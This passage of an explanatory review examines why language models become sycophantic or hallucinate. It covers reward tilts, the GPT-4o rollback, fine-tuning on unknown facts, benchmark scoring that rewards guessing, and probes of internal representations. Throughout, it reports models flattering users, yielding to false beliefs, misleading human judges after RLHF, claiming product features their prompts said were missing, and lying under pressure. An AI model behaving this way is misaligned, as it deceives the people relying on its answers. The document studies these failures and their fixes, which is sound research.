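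The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. None of these assumptions holds in practice. A real policy generalises from one prompt to another, so a positive tilt on medical questions could affect its answers about history. Optimisation may also produce responses that exploit errors in the reward model, which is the general problem of reward over-optimisation.

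### A penalty on agreement

If a positive tilt causes the increase, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays closest to the ordinary optimum, as measured by KL divergence, without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. The solution is to replace the reward on such prompts with r(x, y) − λA(x, y), where

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

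With rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, the necessary penalty λ is 0.5 for every β. Both kinds of response then get 0.5, and agreement returns to 30%, or to 1% for the model that started at 1%. In the case with a few very persuasive responses, the necessary penalty at β = 0.5 is 1.36, even though agreeing responses get a lower reward on average.

The penalty lowers the probability of all agreeing responses by the same factor. It doesn't change the relative probabilities that training would otherwise produce within each group, so training still makes a clear correction more likely relative to a confusing one. The penalty also doesn't reduce the original 30%, so getting sycophancy below the reference model's level requires a larger penalty or a better reference model.

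Applying the penalty requires a detector for agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. Otherwise, it would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Setting a separate λ for each prompt is impractical too, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one λ for all prompts. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues warn that any real detector will be noisy and that a policy trained against it may exploit its mistakes. The policy might, for example, learn to endorse a claim through framing that the detector classifies as neutral.

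Feedback from explicit rules can carry the same bias as human preferences. Shapira and colleagues locate the bias in those preferences, so they see their analysis as support for feedback from rules or other models. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy, it wrote that a grader for social harmony should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used GRPO to train separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, under 20 sets of instructions that emphasised a value and 20 that emphasised its opposite.

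After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for their counterparts. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and grew at every later measurement, and by the end it was positive for all 20 values. But the researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect. When they drew 20 values at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment shows that model graders can transmit a bias towards agreement, but not how often they do so in commercial training.

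### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

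OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The copy on the company's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates the announcement to 29 April and briefly explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In a second, more specific account three days later, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

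This explanation is easy to express as a reward tilt, because the tilt of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their tilts. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward has a tilt of −0.5 and user ratings have a tilt of +1. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the combined tilt is −0.2 and training discourages agreement. If they have 40%, it is +0.1 and training encourages agreement. Changing the weights is therefore enough to reverse the direction, even if each reward stays the same. OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

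OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before deployment measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but this was weak reassurance because the trial relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had entered the reward. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later wrote that it had been wrong to release the update despite their doubts.

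### Sycophancy before preference training

A reward can amplify sycophancy without being its main source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three small models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users or accepting their framing. All scores below are percentages, and "preference training" means DPO or a variant of it.

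| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
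| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. On ELEPHANT, the base models already scored more than half as high as the final models, and scores rose another 27 to 35 points by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The largest increase after that stage was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, which rose 11.7 points in a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Opinion questions have no answer to check, so this increase was probably a side effect.

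The theorems are compatible with these results because they concern the change from the reference model and allow a decrease wherever the tilt is negative. They also predict small changes near the extremes. At SmolLM3's 91.8% agreement with opinions, p(1 − p) is 0.08, less than a third of its maximum. But the results contradict the common assumption that preference training creates most of the sycophancy in a finished model.

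Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then measured how far the training examples lay along it. In all three model families, the chosen responses in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, so by this measure the preference data favoured sycophancy. But the fine-tuning data scored about as high on average in two of the three families, and developers had used between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The measure may partly reflect tone, because the highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad".

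Human preferences could still contribute indirectly. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, and a small model that imitates their answers could inherit their sycophancy. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the developers of those models have not released their training recipes. Results from models with three to eight billion parameters also may not apply to much larger ones. The GPT-4o update suggests that later changes to training can matter considerably at that scale.

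### Current models

Sycophancy remains common in 2026, but measured rates vary widely with the model and the test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models single messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

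Newer models have not always been less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models on adversarial prompts from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more sycophantic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but the generation between them was markedly more sycophantic.

Longer conversations give the user more chances to pressure the assistant. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who adapts to the assistant's replies over five messages. A second model judged whether the assistant had, for example, given way without new evidence or praised the user too much. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the 390 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42.3%, GLM 5.3 in 55.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% came after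 the first reply.

These percentages do not estimate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the scenarios to be difficult. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed only one of two candidate scenarios, they kept that one, which also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to DeepSeek.

They then ran the same scenarios with a system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of scenarios, the prompt raised the rate at which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this increase but left Gemini's sycophancy rate at 24.9%. Nobody had retrained the models between these runs, so they could already give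 a better answer in many of the scenarios they had failed, with different instructions.

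## How imitation and grading produce confident false answers

Models also give false answers when the user has expressed no view to agree with. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

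Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and grading can each contribute to confident false answers. After pretraining, a model has gaps in its knowledge and doesn't reliably admit them. Supervised fine-tuning can train it to answer anyway, and grading can reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model should produce errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof connects generating true statements with recognising them. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then make a test set in which half the strings come from the training distribution and half are random errors. A base model can act as a classifier on this set by accepting any string to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the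 set that it misclassifies (the letters stand for "is it valid") and err the probability that the model generates an error. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can accept errors or reject valid strings. If it accepts a fraction f of all errors, the model generates those errors with total probability at least f, because it gives each one a probability above 1/|E|. Let g be the fraction of the training distribution made up of valid strings that the classifier rejects. A model that matches this distribution puts about the same fraction of its own probability on rejected strings, and δ measures the mismatch. At most |V|/|E| of that probability falls on valid strings, because each rejected string has at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives f + g ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ. Valid strings and errors each make up half the test set, so f + g is twice the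 misclassification rate.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability on the accepted strings as a group, it could reduce its loss by scaling their probabilities down or up, which is an easy change for an optimiser to find. A small δ is a weaker form of calibration than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold. When both corrections are near zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of the test set must generate errors about 20% of the time.

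Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use the number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many are missing from it. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. An estimator devised by Alan Turing then gives a 20% chance that the next such statement from the same source would concern somebody new. A calibrated model puts about that much probability on birthdays it has never seen, and nearly all of its guesses about them are wrong. The 200 birthdays serve only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model may well have memorised them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an earlier version of this result that did not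 cover prompts or "I don't know" responses.

The birthday result assumes that the facts are random and independent, but the general bound also covers errors with other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. The prompt contained everything needed to answer, so V3 failed because it was poorly suited to the task. Base models may also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

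Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that every language model must hallucinate. A program could avoid hallucinating by using a database of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But pretraining rewards modeling ordinary text well, which such a program would not do. Later training can remove hallucinations if it teaches the model when to abstain. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday suggest that some of the information needed to learn this is available. The model may not have represented the right date, but its probability was evidently spread over several dates, which is a sign that it was guessing.

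### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Supervised fine-tuning could teach abstention by example, but the people who write the examples don't know what the model knows. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) traces miscalibration to this mismatch between the model's knowledge and that of the human demonstrator, who may know more. Suppose a demonstrator supplies the birth date of an obscure mathematician. If the model lacks that fact, the update makes it more likely to produce exact dates it has no grounds for. If the demonstrator instead writes "I don't know" about something the model does know, the update teaches it to withhold knowledge. Because models differ in what they know, the same demonstrations cannot suit all of them.

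John Schulman, then at OpenAI, made this argument widely known in his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges* (2023). He argued that supervised fine-tuning is not enough to prevent hallucination and that reinforcement learning can help. The same month, Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) considered the related question of why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations.

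A year later, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they measured what the model already knew. For each question they used ten different prompts and collected one most-probable answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

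The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues first stopped training when accuracy on separate development questions was highest, usually after five to ten passes through the data. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy was clearly worse. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

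Across all the training sets, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples the model had learned. Learning a full set of them lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on new questions of the same types, and by about 3 points on types absent from the training data. Learning where places are could therefore affect answers about who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without grounds.

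They also replaced the training answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the model trained on the original answers attempted every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point. The model trained with the replacements answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

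Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the damage in newer models but doubt that learned guessing explains it. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it already knew reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy showed no such decline when the training set contained only known facts.

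To look for the cause, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. Both kinds should have done similar harm if the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge. With 10,000 facts, intermediate kinds of name did intermediate damage, with more damage from names whose activations were more similar to those of real cities. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently also makes the model more likely to place Milan there.

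Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing changes in the model's outputs. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy and used it as the reference model for a KL penalty. Held-out accuracy then fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. They suggest that the model may still store some of the facts it seems to have forgotten but fail to recall them. If so, a model that places Milan in Greece might still represent it as Italian, but they did not test this.

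These experiments count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Schulman's argument also covers questions the model could never answer, and other evidence supports that part. Gekhman and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions are much like the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training data. The success of "I don't know" labels fits both explanations, because the labels remove both the new facts and the examples of answering without knowledge. Fine-tuning therefore seems to cause hallucination both by damaging stored facts or access to them and by setting how the model responds when it has no answer.

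### When a guess is worth more than abstaining

Grading affects the same choice between answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2, against 0 for abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining.

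A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and abstains on the other 40 scores 60. A model that knows the same 60 but guesses on the rest, with a 20% chance of being right each time, averages a score of 68 and 32 wrong answers. A developer who compared only the scores would choose the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

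They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A guess at 20% confidence now earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is better. An answer at 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and is worth giving. Of the two models above, the one that abstains still scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 68 − 32 × 3 = −28.

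A penalty for wrong answers that the model isn't told about favours whichever models happen to have the right level of caution. If the threshold is stated, a model can do best at every setting by answering only when its probability of being right exceeds that threshold. Researchers can test for this by changing the threshold and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search fails.

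Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks give developers reason to select for models that guess, but they did not measure how much leaderboards have changed any model. The effect is more direct if the same scoring rule is also the training reward. Suppose GRPO draws ten responses to a question, of which two are right, seven are wrong and one abstains. The average reward is 0.2, so the update encourages the two right answers and discourages the wrong answers and the abstention equally. But the nine attempts average 0.22 and the abstention gets 0, so the model becomes more likely to attempt an answer. If all the attempts are wrong, every response gets the same reward and the update does nothing to discourage guessing.

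*TruthRL* (2025) found that training with a reward of this kind soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, whereas a three-valued reward that scored abstaining above a wrong answer preserved some abstention.

### Reward models and hedging

A learned reward model can also favour confident answers because of their wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a typical plain statement would be preferred to a typical hedged one more than 99% of the time.

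The human choices in preference data showed a similar pattern. Annotators tended to reject responses that contained hedges, but they did not favour expressions of certainty. A policy can therefore do well with both the annotators and the reward model by dropping hedges, without adding any emphasis. A model that invents a date of birth usually states it this way, with neither hedges nor emphasis.

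To encourage accurate confidence, a reward model should score hedging lower when the answer is right and the model has good grounds for it, and higher when the answer is wrong. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) appended high or low confidence scores to identical responses and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high confidence score, whether the benchmark marked the response as better or worse.

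Under the formula for the idealised policy, if the reference model hedges half the time and hedged responses score lower by 1, hedging falls to 12% at β = 0.5. It falls by the same amount on questions the model can answer and on those it can't, provided the score gap is the same. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. But comparing finished models doesn't establish that the reward model caused the difference.

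### How much a learned reward is to blame

A model can fabricate answers before any training on rewards. When Gekhman and colleagues asked the PaLM 2-S base model where Benedict is located, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The right answer was Hubbard County, in Minnesota. The prompt included four example questions with answers, which may have encouraged the model to answer.

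Base models can still be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reward training can damage a usable signal of uncertainty, though it does not show that only a learned reward can do so.

Training on automatically checked answers has also produced overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already substantially overconfident, and training made this moderately worse even as its reasoning became more accurate. Its confidence also varied much less from one answer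 to another after training, which can make it harder to use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on models with three and four billion parameters. Rewarding only correctness generally left the models most overconfident, except in one case, where the model often failed to answer in the required format. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) likewise found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration, and that adding a Brier score to the reward, which grades stated confidence against the outcome, improved it.

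Training a model with rewards from a program that checks its answers may also make it less willing to decline a question. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, refusal rates often fall sharply after such training, and models give assertive answers where they previously abstained. The program doesn't reward confident wording, so the likely cause is that a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

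Learned rewards can also reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that training on preferences has reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In a small experiment without peer review, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze trained a reward model on answers about real and invented researchers. For invented people, the preferred response expressed doubt and the rejected one made up a career. For famous people, the preferred response gave information and the rejected one falsely denied knowing them. After about 300 steps of training with this reward, Qwen3-8B questioned the existence of invented people more often and still answered questions about real ones.

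In an earlier attempt, the model began to deny knowing real people. The training examples had contained unequal numbers of real and invented people, and the policy could raise its score without limit. In the later, successful version, kalomaze balanced the examples and trained the policy to match the range of scores that good responses received. The reward worked because its designer knew which people were real and built that knowledge into the comparisons, whereas ordinary graders often can't tell an invented career from a real one.

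Models can therefore fabricate or be overconfident without a learned reward, though a learned reward can add a penalty for hedging that a checking program would not. How a reward scores abstention seems to matter more than whether the reward is learned. None of these experiments measures all the causes in a single model, so they don't show what share of a commercial model's hallucinations comes from each cause.

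### Error rates and willingness to answer in 2026

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model guesses. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), therefore reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions.

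Two models with the same accuracy can differ considerably in how often they abstain. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively. For the 2026 models in the table, Artificial Analysis published the accuracy and the index, and the other figures are calculated from those two. All figures are percentages, and each model ran at a high reasoning setting where the benchmark specified one.

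| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was higher. It answered more questions correctly, which left fewer it could get wrong, but it abstained even less often on those that remained. A user asking these questions would get fewer false answers from GPT-5.5, although the model would look less reliable to a reader who saw only the hallucination rate.

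The models with the most knowledge don't necessarily score highest on the index. In the autumn results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was not among the top three, so it was at most about 66%. That means wrong answers made up at most about 12% of its responses, and its hallucination rate was at most about 35%. Gemini 4 Carbon abstained more often when it didn't know the answer, which more than made up for its lower accuracy.

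The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The index deducts one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With the three-point penalty for a 75% threshold, the same responses would give Fable 5.1 a score of 2 and GPT-5.5 a score of −54. Abstaining on every question would earn 0. However, the models might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

The questions are difficult, so these percentages don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. They also don't separate guesses from firm mistakes. A wrong date counts the same whether the model gave it nearly all of the probability or spread the probability over fifty other dates as well.

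## Whether sycophantic and false answers contradict what the model represents

If a user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model might agree for any of three reasons. It may lack the information, it may represent the correct answer but misreport it, or the user's message may have changed what it represents, so that its activations now represent Sydney as the capital. The answer is the same in all three cases, but a reward that draws on the model's activations can't help if the model never had the information.

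### Observations that separate the explanations

To tell whether a false answer contradicts what a model represents, researchers need at least the model's answer to a neutral prompt and a reading of its activations while it gives the false answer.

| Explanation | Answer to a neutral prompt | Activations during the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Wrong, or different on each attempt | Don't favour the truth |
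| Misreport | Usually right | Favour the truth |
| Changed representation | Right | Favour the user's answer |

Both observations are fallible. A model can fail a neutral prompt even though a probe recovers the right answer from its activations. Probes also make mistakes, and some of these can look as if the model's representation has changed. If a model gives in to users on 100 questions but represents the truth every time, a probe that is right 80% of the time would still favour the user's answer on 20 of them. Researchers can estimate that error rate by testing the probe on conversations in which the user pushed just as hard but the model kept to the right answer.

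A model can also fit two of these descriptions at once, because it computes separate activations for every token at every layer. The truth may be recoverable from some of them while the user's answer dominates others.

### Belief and statement before and after preference training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF the model was better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming tasks. This doesn't show that the model's answers contradicted what it represented, because a model with no right answer to give can also learn to argue better for a wrong one.

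A later study found a similar pattern in a different setting and added a measure of belief. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. A liar's statements still depend on what the liar believes, whereas a bullshitter's do not. Their index therefore measures how weakly a model's claims are related to its beliefs:

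index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Each statement has a belief p, the probability that the model gives to its being true, and a claim, which is either "true" or "false". The mean of p is μ₁ for "true" claims and μ₀ for "false" claims, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of "true" claims. The correlation r is near 1 for a sincere model and near −1 for one that systematically lies, so both have an index near 0. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are almost unrelated. Liang and colleagues measured p by asking the model about the same fact in a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of the first token of its answer.

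In the main experiment, the model acted as a shopping assistant with private information about three products. The user wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Liang and colleagues varied whether the assistant's prompt described the cheapest product as having or lacking the feature, or left the matter open. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of responses that claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

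| Information in the assistant's prompt | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The last row is the best evidence of misreporting, because the prompt contained the fact and ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Llama-2-7B changed similarly, from 18.8% to 70.9%. When the prompt did not state the fact, the assistant had nothing to contradict, so its false claims were closer to hallucination.

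The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The trained model claimed features much more often, even where its measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

The index can rise without the model becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. The correlation between belief and claim is then 0.87, and the index is 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, even though the model's beliefs still completely determine its claims. The trained assistant may likewise have become much more willing to make favourable claims without ignoring the facts altogether, since it still claimed missing features less often than real ones. Either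 way, it often claimed features it had rated as unlikely.

This experiment also used an unusually narrow reward. Commercial developers generally combine several rewards, so the size of the change is weak evidence about their models.

Some misleading answers don't contradict anything the model represents. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its high risk. Liang and colleagues found that paltering became more frequent after RLHF, and that the average loss to the user from each instance rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale for the value of users' decisions. A probe that detects false statements could miss paltering entirely.

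*The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), tests whether finished models say what they believe. It uses neutral prompts to find out what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. The benchmark counts a model as accurate if its beliefs are true and honest if its statements match its beliefs, so a model that sincerely repeats a common misconception is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models of the time often lied under pressure. Since the benchmark measures belief in a separate conversation, it cannot rule out that the pressure changed what the model represented.

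### Where the user's opinion enters the computation

Researchers look for such a change by following the answer through the network. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Components called attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Researchers use the logit lens to apply the model's final output step to an intermediate layer and see which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

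Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of around seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. The results for the two kinds of prompt diverged at around layers 16 to 19 of 32, where the lens increasingly favoured the right answer under the neutral prompt and the user's answer under the prompt with the opinion. With the opinion present, the right answer did not build up a strong lead at any layer.

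So despite the paper's title, the model did not seem to settle on the right answer and then discard it. But the logit lens detects only information already in the form the output step uses, and the right answer could have been present in another form.

In the same experiments, the models evidently did not weigh the user's opinion sensibly as evidence. If they had, a professor's opinion should have changed their answers more than a beginner's, but claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Wording mattered more. Models agreed with a belief more often when the user wrote "I believe" than when it was attributed to somebody else, by an average of 13.6 points. An opinion might still change a model's representations in some cruder way.

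*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separated how the user's opinion reaches the model from how the model chooses an answer. The study used questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly alone but got wrong once the user gave a wrong opinion. As a control, the researchers removed the opinion and swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved from D to B, for example. The model's answer also moved to B, but because it followed the content of the option.

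They then used activation patching, replacing the last token's activations at each layer with those from the neutral run and checking whether the model returned to its original letter. In the swapped-letter runs, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. In the runs with an opinion, it began to restore the original letter at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and it biases the retrieval.

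A small group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Probes on these heads recovered the user's answer well but not the correct one. Later heads, which retrieve the answer, strongly encoded the correct answer under the neutral prompt and the user's answer when the prompt included an opinion. At the position where the model produces its answer, this looks more like a change in what the model represents than a false report of it. The correct answer may still have been recoverable from other tokens, such as those of the correct option.

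Switching off the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on neutral prompts. This is useful evidence about which parts of the model transmit the opinion, but the intervention works much like deleting the opinion from the prompt. It shows that the model still has the information, which was already clear from its neutral answers, but not what the model represented while agreeing. In Mistral and Gemma models of similar size, the opinion signal was spread across more heads.

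The early heads don't simply copy a letter. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with free-form answers, with opinions given only after the model's first answer, and with descriptions such as "the lightest and most abundant element" in place of "hydrogen". In each case, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before.

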